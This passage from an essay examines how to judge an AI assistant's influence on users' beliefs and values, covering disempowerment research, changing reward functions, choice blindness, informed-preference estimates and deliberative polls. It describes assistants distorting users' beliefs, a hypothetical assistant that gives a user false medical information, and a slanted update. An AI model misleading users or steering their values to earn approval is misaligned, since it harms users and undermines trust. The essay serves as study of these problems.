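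Little time passed before participants in this study were asked again. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, so the change from 3.74 to 2.65 came from the new information, not the passage of time. The information was also correct and decisive. Whether a television has an 8K screen is a matter of fact, and the researchers knew the answer because they had written the table.

No such table exists for Ruth. A simulator could show her father falling in an empty flat or managing well with a paid carer, and what five years away would do for her career. But nobody could score her choice to take the job abroad without first deciding what she owed him. Liang and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this difficulty when they note that people value the same outcome differently and that a simple simulation may miss how causes unfold through a long process with many stages.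 Simulation could still help Ruth predict what might follow from her decision, and showing her twenty plausible futures instead of one would keep her from judging it by one lucky or unlucky outcome.

### Approval in real conversations

A user whom an assistant has misled about her brother's motives may never find out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues searched conversations with Claude for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to form a false picture of reality, make value judgments that are not authentically hers, or act in ways that don't fit her values. They call the disempowerment actualized when the transcript contains signs that it happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the assistant wrote for her.

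They had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December 2025 to estimate how common this is, and used a separate set of data to see what users thought of it. Of the 1.5 million conversations, 0.076% had severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and an assistant that talks about ageing parents would have many conversations of that sort. Across the whole set, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted picture of reality, and 0.018% showed signs of distorted action.

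The researchers found no actualized distortion of value judgments in those 1.5 million conversations. Ruth's complaint about guilt would fall into this category. They warn against reading the result as good news, since their strict rule misses anyone who does not voice regret in the same conversation, including people like Ruth, who reached her conclusion in the spring, outside the chat.

To study approval, Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than the sample average. So did interactions in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when the transcript contained markers of distorted value judgments or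 actions.

The result for false beliefs matches what happened in the shop before customers learned the truth. Someone who still believes what the assistant told her has no reason to give it a lower rating. The researchers read summaries of such cases from the December data and found that most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret, even after ending relationships or filing documents because of what they believed. If a company had asked them again a month later, many would presumably have approved again.

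The low ratings for distorted values and actions are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers found these cases using markers that often include regret, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" after sending a message the assistant drafted. People who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly, so the low scores come partly from how the researchers selected the cases. They show that users report distortions they notice and dislike, but not how users rate distortions they haven't noticed. The above-average ratings for conversations with only the potential for distortion suggest that ratings for unnoticed distortions may be high.

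Sharma and colleagues list other limits. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. People who rate conversations are not typical of all users, the data come from one assistant, and the classifiers make mistakes. A more charitable explanation of the approval is that some people may sincerely want to hand certain decisions to someone else, as patients do with doctors, and a high rating may accurately express that wish.

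The researchers also tested whether a preference model, which is trained to predict human preferences and used to score an assistant's answers, shared the users' bias toward disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model to select the highest-scoring ones. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. Training a preference model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness thus avoided the bias in the users' raw ratings but did not correct the behaviour. The researchers propose several remedies, including an assistant that checks in with users from time to time, which would make the follow-up question part of the product.

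### Judging a change from inside it

The formulas for the shop assume that the customer's preferences stay fixed. She wants an 8K screen before the conversation, during it and when she opens the box, so learning the outcome can only correct her beliefs. The update to the assistant, however, changed what some users care about. For those users, there are at least two answers to how well their lives have gone by their own preferences, one for each set of preferences.

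Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of this situation. A Markov decision process, the usual way of modelling a sequence of decisions, has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has a whole family of reward functions $R_\theta$, one for each set of preferences $\theta$ that the person might have, and the AI's actions can influence which $\theta$ she has next. One and the same event can then receive two scores:

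$$R_\theta(s, a, s') \neq R_{\theta'}(s, a, s').$$

Here $s$ is the state before the action $a$, and $s'$ is the state after it. If Ruth cancels a work trip to take her father to hospital, the day might score −1 under her preferences from last autumn and +2 under her present ones.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural ways of deciding what an aligned AI should aim for in such a model. Each one either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. According to Kanwal and Tran, the methods differ in which moment of a person's life they favour. An AI that learns from demonstrations gives priority to early preferences, a recommender system to the user's immediate reaction, and RLHF to people's evaluations after an interaction. If only the later preferences count, an AI can do well by giving people preferences that are easy to satisfy.

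The most cautious of these standards is to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. This would have protected Ruth from a change she dreaded. It would also have ruled out every conversation, however honest, that left her with a view her earlier self disliked, because a score of −1 from any standpoint is enough to rule out an action. Doing nothing always passes, as Kanwal and Tran point out, so the company would often have to keep the assistant from discussing parents.

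Kanwal and Tran call their own proposal constructive alignment. They start from the idea that people partly form their preferences through interaction, including interaction with AI, and conclude that developers should govern how this happens instead of trying to prevent it. In their model, an AI tries to improve a person's well-being over a whole course of events $\tau$, within limits on how it may change her along the way. One limit concerns reflective endorsement:

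$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T), \qquad J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) < \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}.$$

$D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied the person is with what happened, judged by her preferences $\theta_T$ at the end time $T$. It is high if she would prefer some readily available revision of events. For example, Ruth might wish that the assistant had brought up her father once and then left the subject alone. The threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate.

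This states the later rating precisely and shows where the standpoint enters. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on $T$. Ruth feels used in March, but by the following March she might be grateful, or too tired to care. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a period of time, and they leave open how to elicit $D_{\text{refl}}$ and which parts of the past count as revisable.

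Moving $T$ cannot solve a further problem. Before Priya and Martin use the updated assistant, a researcher asks each of them to imagine becoming someone who spends every Saturday looking after a parent, and to score that change from −3 to +3. Both answer −1. The assistant then helps Priya understand a letter from her mother's doctor, and she correctly learns that her mother has been mixing up her heart tablets. It falsely tells Martin that men with his father's condition can't safely live alone. Both begin to spend Saturdays with their parents, come to believe that children owe their parents this much, and now score the change at +2.

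| | Priya | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | −1 | −1 |
| What the assistant said | true | false |
| Score after | +2 | +2 |
| Dissatisfaction at time $T$ | low | low |

A researcher cannot tell these two people apart from their later ratings, or from any calculation that combines their earlier and later ratings, because both people gave the same two ratings, −1 and +2. Waiting longer may make the problem worse, because Martin sees his father coping well week after week and concludes that the visits are working.

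What separates them is the accuracy of their beliefs, and Kanwal and Tran have another limit for this, which they call epistemic integrity. An AI should not be expected to increase a person's factual errors on matters that shape her preferences. Suppose both users initially think it 80% likely that their parent is safe living alone, and afterwards think it only 10% likely. Priya's mother is not safe and Martin's father is. Counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, and squaring the distance between belief and truth, gives the Brier score, one of the measures of error that Kanwal and Tran suggest:

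$$\text{Priya: } (0.8-0)^2 = 0.64 \;\rightarrow\; (0.1-0)^2 = 0.01$$

$$\text{Martin: } (0.8-1)^2 = 0.04 \;\rightarrow\; (0.1-1)^2 = 0.81$$

Priya's error nearly disappears, while Martin's becomes about twenty times as large. The limit would therefore allow the influence on her but not the influence on him, even though they give the same verdict.

To apply it, someone has to know the truth about the parent. Kanwal and Tran restrict it to factual error and exclude moral disagreement, so it can't score the belief that children owe their parents more. The practical lesson is to correct Martin's mistake before asking for his verdict. He may then withdraw it or find that he values the Saturdays for other reasons.

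The remaining limits in Kanwal and Tran's framework concern how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences compared with a chosen baseline, whether it sets her immediate wants against her deeper commitments, and whether it keeps her options open when her preferences are uncertain. Ruth's approval does not guarantee that any of these limits is met. Kanwal and Tran accept that deciding which changes count as improvements requires moral commitments that are not part of the mathematics.

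### What people know about their own changes

To judge a change in her views later, a user also has to know what she used to think and have some idea of why she stopped thinking it. Experiments on choice blindness give reasons to doubt that people know either.

In the original experiment, by Johansson and colleagues in 2005, people looked at pairs of photographs and picked the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected face instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of these swaps went unnoticed at the time, and 70% were still undetected at the end of the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial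 Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that the reasons people gave for swapped choices did not differ significantly from those they gave for real ones in how certain, specific, emotional and complex they were.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick on moral opinions. Participants filled in a paper survey on general principles and on current controversies, and the researchers then secretly reversed two of their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked moments earlier.

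If people can do this within minutes, Ruth may not remember after eight months how she felt about her duties last autumn, and she could fluently explain her change of heart in a way that is quite different from how it happened. Poor memory is easy to make up for. The company should record users' views before the update and show each person an accurate copy of her earlier answers when it asks for her verdict. It is harder to find a substitute for her explanation of why she changed.

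There are good objections to drawing larger conclusions. Someone who accepts a sheet of paper as a record of her answers may be trusting it over her memory, which is usually sensible, or she may be too polite to accuse the experimenter of a mistake. People can also have a view on a controversial question and still be able to argue for the other side, since thoughtful people often see the case against their own position. And 31% of the participants in the moral survey noticed both reversals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have no settled moral opinions at all.

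Self-relevance did not make adolescents and children pay more attention to their choices, according to the title of the study of those age groups, though neither choosing a photograph nor answering a survey resembles giving up a job. Another difficulty is that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, which *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* also describes. Ruth will notice if someone tells her that she took the job abroad, but she may not notice how much of her approval developed after she turned it down.

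These findings therefore give little reason to doubt that Ruth now approves of her view, as she says. They do give good reason to doubt her account of what produced it, and so her verdict on the assistant's methods. AI assistance seems to raise the same doubt. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that a model's advice on moral dilemmas shifts people's later judgments. They also describe research in which people wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one side of a debate. The writers' attitudes moved towards that side, most did not realize that the model had influenced them, and warnings did not weaken the effect.

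### How long to wait

The right delay depends on how long the influence lasts, and some influence is very brief. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants advised a stranger and then reported their own values in each of three rounds, and only the second round involved AI. Most of that round's shift towards personal interests came from values such as personal achievement. By the end of the third round, which took a typical participant about six minutes, the differences from the group that had read a fixed text ranged from −0.06 to +0.08 on a six-point scale, and none was statistically significant.

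A researcher who waited until the next day to ask participants about their values would have found almost no change, and would have correctly concluded that their lasting values had not changed detectably. But by then each participant had already advised a stranger during the second round. One dilemma concerned a better-paid job in another city, far from the place the stranger and his partner preferred. The participants' advice kept words and ideas from their own conversations with the AI. Rahman and colleagues did not score which course of action participants recommended, so we don't know whether the temporary shift changed the advice.

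Ruth could have accepted or refused her job in a similar state. If so, asking her in June whether she endorses a change in her values would make little sense, because her values would be back where they were, but her decision would still stand. For temporary effects like this, the company has to measure people's values when they decide, and later ask them about the decision itself. The moral shifts in the studies by Teng and Lyu lasted at least two weeks, so a single follow-up date cannot suit every effect.

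There is an argument for waiting as long as possible. Liang and colleagues prove that a comparison of two AI policies based on $N$ steps of hindsight gets closer to the true comparison as $N$ grows. The largest possible error is

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest reward that one step can bring, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If a step is a month and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a researcher who stops after six months could still be missing up to 48% of the full range of possible outcomes. After two years, the figure is about 7%.

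The proof assumes that preferences stay the same, but Ruth's change. With a longer wait, she learns more about how things turned out for her father, but the assistant, her choice and two more years of life also have longer to shape the preferences she judges it with. A company can reduce this problem by asking at several dates and publishing all the answers, including those from before the update, but it still has to say which answer it treats as decisive.

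Researchers can also ask users later how they are doing, instead of asking them to judge the AI's influence. In a randomized trial, nobody needs to know what changed a particular user, because comparing the groups reveals any average effect. The UK AI Security Institute ran such a trial on personal advice, which Luettgau and colleagues published in 2025 under a title that states the result, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. *Who's in Charge?* groups it with a second randomized trial of sustained conversation with AI, by Kirk and colleagues, and reports that neither found any discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being.

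Following advice is a stronger sign of approval at the time than a thumbs-up, but in this trial it brought no measurable benefit later. That is a reason not to treat following advice as evidence that an assistant does its users good. The result is not evidence that users would regret the advice, since people can be glad of a decision that made them no happier. Well-being is an especially poor substitute for endorsement when a decision involves duty. Ruth may sleep badly for a year, lose touch with friends and score lower on mood questionnaires, and still think she was right to stay.

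## Adding information before asking

Waiting did not correct Martin's belief that his father can't safely live alone. A researcher could correct it by showing him what doctors know about his father's condition, and then ask what he thinks of his new view. If he also heard the case against that view, his answer would be an informed judgment. Researchers can obtain such judgments by experiment or estimate them statistically. In an experiment, they give information to some people and compare their answers with those of people who did not get it. The statistical method gives nobody new information, and instead uses the opinions of people who already know a lot to predict what everyone would think with the same knowledge. Neither method involves anything close to the full information that Brandt and Railton had in mind.

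### Giving the information to a random half

Suppose the company asks a random sample of users whether adult children should arrange their working lives around a parent who needs help. Before the question, a computer assigns half of them to read a briefing on care. The other half read something equally long about an unrelated subject, since ten minutes of thinking about one's parents could change the answer by itself. The effect of the information is the difference between the shares who agree:

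$$\text{effect} = \bar Y_{\text{briefed}} - \bar Y_{\text{not briefed}}.$$

Because chance decides who is given the briefing, the two halves are alike on average in education, family history and everything else, including traits that nobody measured. The researcher has to keep people who skipped the briefing in the briefed half, because dropping them would leave only the most patient readers in that half.

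Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, used surveys and randomized experiments to test whether single facts change political opinions. Facts such as whether the crime rate was rising or falling and how much of the US federal budget went to foreign aid significantly influenced people's judgments. Gilens concludes that ignorance of such facts leads many Americans to hold views they would not otherwise hold. Tests of general political knowledge did not capture this effect well, since someone can name every member of the cabinet without knowing how small the foreign aid budget is. The new facts made the most difference to people with the most general knowledge, who seem better able to work them into an opinion.

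The company should therefore test what readers know about care, such as what a night carer costs, and supply the facts they lack. It should also expect the same briefing to have less effect on some readers than on others, even when they all lack the same facts.

### Predicting opinion at full knowledge

Political scientists call the statistical estimate "enlightened preferences". Larry Bartels published a version of the method in 1996, as did Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, and Scott Althaus applied it to public opinion on policy in 1998. The researcher:

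1. asks each person for an opinion, some background such as age, income and family situation, and answers to a knowledge test;
2. fits a model of how opinion depends on knowledge, on background, and on the two in combination;
3. uses the model to predict each person's opinion with a perfect knowledge score, leaving the background as it is;
4. averages the predictions.

Let $Y_i$ be 1 if person $i$ agrees and 0 if not, $K_i$ her knowledge score from 0 to 1, and $X_i$ her background. Then

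$$\Pr(Y_i = 1) = F\big(\alpha + \beta K_i + \gamma X_i + \delta K_i X_i\big),$$

where $F$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The term $\gamma X_i$ describes how background goes with opinion among people who know nothing, and $\delta K_i X_i$ describes how that pattern changes as people know more. Setting every $K_i$ to 1 gives the estimate for a population of $N$ people:

$$P^{*} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(\hat\alpha + \hat\beta + (\hat\gamma + \hat\delta)X_i\big).$$

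The hats mark values estimated from the survey. In an invented example, group A consists of users whose parents don't need help yet, and group B of users who already look after a parent. The model produces these results for the question about working lives:

| | Share of users | Agree now | Agree at full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| Group B | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 100% | 48% | 43% |

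The bottom row is a weighted average. Agreement now is $0.6 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 30 = 48$, and at full knowledge it is $0.6 \times 45 + 0.4 \times 40 = 43$. Perhaps people in group A learn how much care a frail parent needs, while people in group B learn about help that would let them keep their jobs. Among 1,000 users, 90 fewer people in group A would agree and 40 more in group B would. The total drops by only 50, although at least 130 people would answer differently.

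A model without $\delta$ could not have produced this table, because it would have moved both groups in the same direction. This has mattered in research on the American tax cut of 2001. In 2005 Bartels argued that ignorance accounted for the strong support for the tax cut, since better-informed people were more likely to view it negatively. A reanalysis of the same data let the effect of information vary with people's politics and found that better-informed Republicans supported the tax cut more than less-informed ones did.

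The model keeps the population's mix of backgrounds. Counting only the users with top scores would be simpler, but if many of them were carers, the result would reflect their background as much as their knowledge.

In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels describes his original 1996 study as a comparison of the votes people cast in presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 with the votes they would have cast if "fully informed". The average voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about ten percentage points. Some of these errors cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. In The Wilson Quarterly's *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels places actual choices about halfway between fully informed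 votes and a coin toss. If an informed version of a voter had an 80% chance of choosing one candidate, the actual voter's chance would be roughly 65%.

The same article describes a less demanding standard. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk took voters' party loyalties, policy positions and opinions of the candidates' performance as given, and found that about 70% had voted for the candidate who matched them best. Bartels objects that those loyalties and opinions may rest on mistakes. The company could likewise take Ruth's priorities as she states them and check whether her new view fits them, or estimate what her priorities would be if she knew more. Taking her priorities as stated requires less guesswork, but it can't detect an assistant that changed them with false information.

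Althaus looked at policy questions from American national surveys of 1988 and 1992, and found that the public appeared more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would have if everyone had been equally well informed. So the company can't assume that a better-informed public would want more family duty, or that it would want less.

In all of this work, "full knowledge" means a perfect score on a particular test. If hardly anyone in group A scores above 0.7, the model has to extrapolate how opinion would change above that score.

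### Did the assistant inform its users or mislead them?

To judge the update, the company can brief a random half of the exposed group and a random half of the unexposed group. Suppose that without a briefing, 54% of exposed users and 46% of unexposed users think that children owe their parents more care than most people give. The assistant has moved opinion by 8 points. The briefing could then lead to any of these results, among others:

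| | No briefing | Exposed users lacked the facts | Unexposed users lacked the facts | The facts make no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 54% | 47% | 54% | 54% |
| Unexposed | 46% | 46% | 53% | 46% |
| Gap | 8 points | 1 point | 1 point | 8 points |

Reporting only the gap would hide the difference between the two middle results. If the exposed users move toward the unexposed users' view, their new view depended on something that the briefing corrected, as with Martin, whom the assistant misinformed. If the unexposed users move toward the exposed users' view instead, the assistant had probably been telling people true and relevant things that the others learned only from the briefing, as it did with Priya. An unchanged gap suggests that the assistant influenced what people care about, or that the briefing left out whatever had persuaded them.

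The statistical version needs no briefing. The researcher adds to the model a term for exposure, $E_i$, and another for exposure combined with knowledge:

$$F\big(\alpha + \beta K_i + \gamma X_i + \delta K_i X_i + \eta E_i + \theta K_i E_i\big).$$

She then predicts everyone's opinion at $K = 1$, once with $E = 1$ and once with $E = 0$. The difference between the averages is the influence that would remain among fully informed people. One survey is enough for this, but the result can't count as anyone's endorsement, because it is only a prediction of what users like Ruth would say.

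The estimate also goes wrong if people's knowledge came from the assistant. Suppose the updated assistant often mentions that many carers are glad they stayed, but never mentions what caring does to their earnings. If the test asks about carers' satisfaction and not their earnings, exposed users will score well, and the model will treat the opinion they absorbed as the enlightened one. The company can reduce this problem by testing knowledge before the update and by having people who have not seen the assistant's answers write the test. It can also estimate the link between knowledge and opinion using only unexposed users, then apply that estimate to everyone. The company would still have no group that has learned nothing from AI, since unexposed users have been talking to the old assistant.

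A test should also record wrong answers separately from "I don't know." If both score zero, Martin, who is confident and mistaken, gets the same score as someone who has never thought about the question, even though he might dismiss a fact that the other person would accept.

### Facts, opposing arguments and the assistant's slant

So far, "information" has meant facts about the issue, such as the cost of home care, but a user can know all of these without having heard a good case for the other side. For someone whose view has moved towards stronger duties, this case could be that parents choose to have children and can't impose a duty on them by doing so, or that expecting care from children usually means expecting it from daughters. Someone who has moved towards weaker duties should hear that a parent's need creates a duty even if nobody agreed to it, and that a paid carer can't replace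 a son or daughter in every respect. People who hold each position should write the case for it, or at least confirm that it reflects their view, because an opponent's summary often leaves out the reason supporters find most convincing.

Users can also be given facts about the assistant's own slant, rather than about parents or duty. The company might tell them that an update in March made the assistant raise parents in about one in five conversations about work, up from one in fifty, and that it mentioned carers' regrets much less often than their satisfaction. Users would then have a reason to look again at what the assistant left out, but no direct reason to think the view false.

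If a single briefing contains all three kinds of information, the researcher can't tell which one changed people's minds. She can instead randomize whether each kind is included, which makes eight versions of the briefing. With 4,000 participants, each version goes to 500 people, but she can still estimate the average effect of the opposing arguments by comparing the 2,000 people who saw them with the 2,000 who did not. If opinion is evenly divided, the margin of error for that comparison is about three percentage points.

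The statistical method works mainly for facts about the issue, because a quiz can check whether someone knows what a care home costs but can't easily check whether she has appreciated the strength of an argument. The method also requires that some people in the survey already have the knowledge. If no user knows about the March update, the company has to tell people about the slant and see how they respond.

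### An experiment on showing people an AI's values

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tried a disclosure of this kind with 149 people, 76 in the United States and 73 in India. Each person wrote two short texts, such as a piece about a favourite food or holiday, or an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

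To describe the AI's values, the researchers asked the same model fifteen questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, at least ten times each and showed the typical answers in bar charts. In these charts, the AI rated family, friends and work as very important and religion as not very important. The main outcome was reliance, the share of characters in the finished text that came from the AI.

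| What participants did before writing | Participants | AI's share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the values questions themselves | 40 | 36.4% |
| Saw the AI's values | 39 | 23.8% |
| Answered the questions, then saw the AI's values | 34 | 29.7% |
| Answered the questions, then saw the AI's values beside their own | 36 | 32.2% |

People who saw only the AI's values relied on it about a third less than the first group, which saw no disclosure. This drop was statistically significant, but the smaller drops in the other two groups were not. The average reduction across the three groups was about 20%, the figure Gao and colleagues give in their summary. The comparison with people's own values produced the smallest drop, though the researchers had expected it to work best. They suggest that the comparison may have made the AI seem more like a person and so more trustworthy, or that people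 found bar charts too crude a picture of their values.

Reliance was much higher among Indian participants than among Americans. Without the disclosure, it was 51.0% for Indians and 21.9% for Americans. Among those who saw only the AI's values, it was 35.7% and 11.3%.

The evidence that the disclosure caused the drop is fairly weak. A test of all four groups together found no significant difference in reliance ($p = 0.127$). The significant comparison has 156 degrees of freedom for 79 people, so it appears to count each person's two texts as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The two groups it compares also did the tasks in different orders. The group with no disclosure answered the values questions before writing, while the group with the large drop answered them afterwards, and answering questions about family and religion may itself affect how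 people write. A cleaner comparison is between the group with no disclosure and the group that answered the questions and then saw the AI's values. Reliance was 36.4% in the first group and 29.7% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.114$).

If the effect is real, participants seem to have become warier of the AI in general. They were probably not reacting to slanted suggestions. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare all 21,557 suggestions with the values in the charts, and most were neutral. About 30% supported the statement that family is very important, but 98% were unrelated to the statement that religion is not very important. They acknowledge that they did not design the charts to reflect the AI's values fully.

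The study also measured how much of the AI's text people kept, not whether their beliefs changed. Rahman and colleagues describe research in which warnings did not stop a slanted writing assistant from shifting people's attitudes. A disclosure might lead Ruth to write her own email to her brother without undoing the assistant's effect on her opinion of their father.

### When a disclosure makes people reject good advice

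General wariness can do harm. If Priya learns that the company's update made the assistant talk about parents more often, she may dismiss its correct warning about her mother's tablets as part of the slant.

On factual matters, researchers can measure this mistake by showing participants ten true and ten false claims from the assistant, with and without the disclosure. Suppose that without it, people accept eight of the true claims and six of the false ones. If they accept eight and three with the disclosure, it has helped them tell true claims from false ones. If they accept five and three, they have rejected three more claims of each kind and are no better at telling the two apart.

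There is no such answer key for what children owe their parents. Researchers can still show two randomly assigned groups the same argument for stronger duties, telling one group that the assistant wrote it and the other that a nurse did. The nurse would have to agree beforehand to put her name to it. If people reject the argument only when they think it came from the assistant, they are judging the source. This may be reasonable when they have to take the speaker's word for a claim, such as a statistic nobody can check, but Ruth can weigh an argument about duty herself. Asking separately about the view and the process helps here too, because users who resent the process can say so without giving up the view.

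### Knowledge, experience and the choice of facts

People who know a lot about care may differ from others in ways that a survey doesn't measure. Suppose that half of all users have nursed a relative. They score 0.9 on the knowledge test, and 40% of them agree that children should arrange their working lives around a parent. The other half score 0.4, and 60% agree. Suppose also that knowledge has no effect on opinion in either half. In a straight-line model that leaves out nursing, the whole 20-point difference will appear to be an effect of knowledge. The model will predict that agreement would fall from 50% to 36% if everyone had a perfect score, when in fact it would not change.

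Asking people whether they have nursed a relative and adding the answer to the model would account for that trait, but there will always be others that nobody thought of. Randomly assigning who gets a briefing deals with all of them at once, so the company should run a small experiment alongside the survey and see whether briefed users move towards the predicted opinion. A mismatch would not prove the model wrong, because the experiment supplies a dozen facts in ten minutes, whereas well-informed people may have learned theirs over years and connected them with much else. It is also debatable whether nursing a relative should count as a distortion to remove, since it gives people experience that a briefing can't supply.

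Whoever chooses the facts can strongly influence the result. A list with six facts about carers' exhaustion and one about parents' loneliness will lower support for family duty, even if every item is true. Organizers of deliberative polls face the same problem with their briefing materials. The company should not write the list alone, since it has an interest in the outcome. It could ask people on several sides of the question to propose facts, have independent experts check them, and keep the thirty that pass. Each participant would then see six chosen at random. The researcher could estimate and publish each fact's effect, so that a critic who thinks one is misleading could see how much the result depends on it.

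This doesn't make the choice neutral, because someone still decides which sides may propose facts and when a true statement is too misleading to include. But it gives people specific disagreements to examine instead of a general suspicion of bias.

People who agree on the facts may still disagree about duty. Ruth and her brother could agree about their father's illness, the cost of a carer, her likely salary abroad and how she would feel in ten years, and he could still think she owes it to their father to stay while she thinks she doesn't. In the invented example, 43% agree at full knowledge, but that doesn't establish who is right. A briefing can show how much of a disagreement depends on the facts it contains, and the opposing arguments may change some people's minds about the rest. If a hundred well-informed users still disagree, more facts alone are unlikely to bring them together, and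 they may learn more from talking to one another.

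## Deliberative polls, and how one could test an AI's influence

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative group of people before and after the group studies and discusses an issue. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, began developing the method in the late 1980s and conducted the first such poll in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026). An ordinary poll records what people think now, often about questions they have barely considered. Fishkin wants to know what they would think if they had time, balanced information and people of other opinions to talk to. For the company with the updated assistant, the second survey would record people's judgment, after deliberation, about what adult children owe their parents.

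### The steps and what each one is for

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Researchers draw a random sample and make sure that it matches the population on important traits. If they relied on volunteers, a weekend about family duty would attract mostly people who already feel strongly about it.
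2. Everyone in the sample answers a survey before seeing or discussing any of the material. These answers are the baseline for measuring change.
3. Participants receive a briefing with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the subject checks it for balance and accuracy. With a good briefing, each side's case reaches every group, even a group in which nobody holds that view.
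4. Organizers randomly assign participants to small groups, which brings together people who would not normally talk about politics. A trained moderator takes each group through the competing arguments without hinting at her own opinion.
5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Participants can then ask about things that the authors of the briefing left out.
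6. Participants answer the original survey again, in confidence. Nobody votes by show of hands, so people have less reason to go along with their group.
7. A control group answers both surveys without receiving the briefing or joining the discussions. If its opinions change as well, the cause must lie outside the event, for example in the news.

Unlike a deliberative poll, a citizens' jury brings together up to two dozen people who try to agree on a recommendation. *Deliberative Distortions* defines deliberation as a serious, open-minded and even-handed weighing of the merits, which may or may not end in consensus, and which real discussions achieve to different degrees. Individual answers suit the company better, because a jury could agree on a sentence such as "children owe their parents some care" while its members disagree about everything that matters to Ruth.

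### America in One Room

The best-known deliberative poll took place in Dallas over a long weekend in September 2019. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from across the United States and a control group of 844. All but three of the 526 stayed to the end. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. Before and after the discussions, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

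Fishkin and colleagues focused on 26 proposals that divided the parties sharply at the start. To qualify, a proposal needed at least 15% of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, with majorities of the two parties on opposite sides. After the weekend, the parties' average positions were closer on 22 of the 26. The parties had moved significantly closer or ended up on the same side on 19. Twenty of the movements were significant when compared with those in the control group.

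Some of the changes were very large. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the US fell from 79% to 40%. Three other proposals show how differently the two parties could move:

| Proposal | Republican support | Democratic support |
|---|---|---|
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 36% → 61% | 89% → 95% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 23% → 62% | 66% → 88% |
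| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 15% → 5% | 62% → 21% |

Both parties became more favourable to the first two proposals and less favourable to the third, rather than simply moving towards each other's positions. Bzdek, drawing on a book by Fishkin, reports some of the reasons. Many Republicans had been concerned that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and might be a source of crime, but learned in the discussions that these immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. Many Democrats liked the bond until they understood how much it would cost. These are largely factual corrections that a briefing can supply, so the company should be cautious about expecting equally large changes on a question of duty.

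People who began at 0 or 10 moved too, and the two parties' strongest partisans ended up closer together on all 26 proposals. Some of this would have happened without deliberation, because someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards, but the result held on all 26 after comparison with the control group. Participants also became warmer towards their opponents. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average feeling towards Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' towards Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's feelings hardly changed.

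Deliberation does not bring people together on every subject. On the 21 proposals that had divided the parties less sharply, Republicans and Democrats moved significantly closer on only five. Opinion on immigration moved markedly towards more sympathy for immigrants. This could mean that the event was slanted or that people had learned something, and the surveys can't settle which. The sample included only registered voters, so it contained no undocumented immigrants, although many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances. A poll of the assistant's users would leave out most of their ageing parents in the same way.

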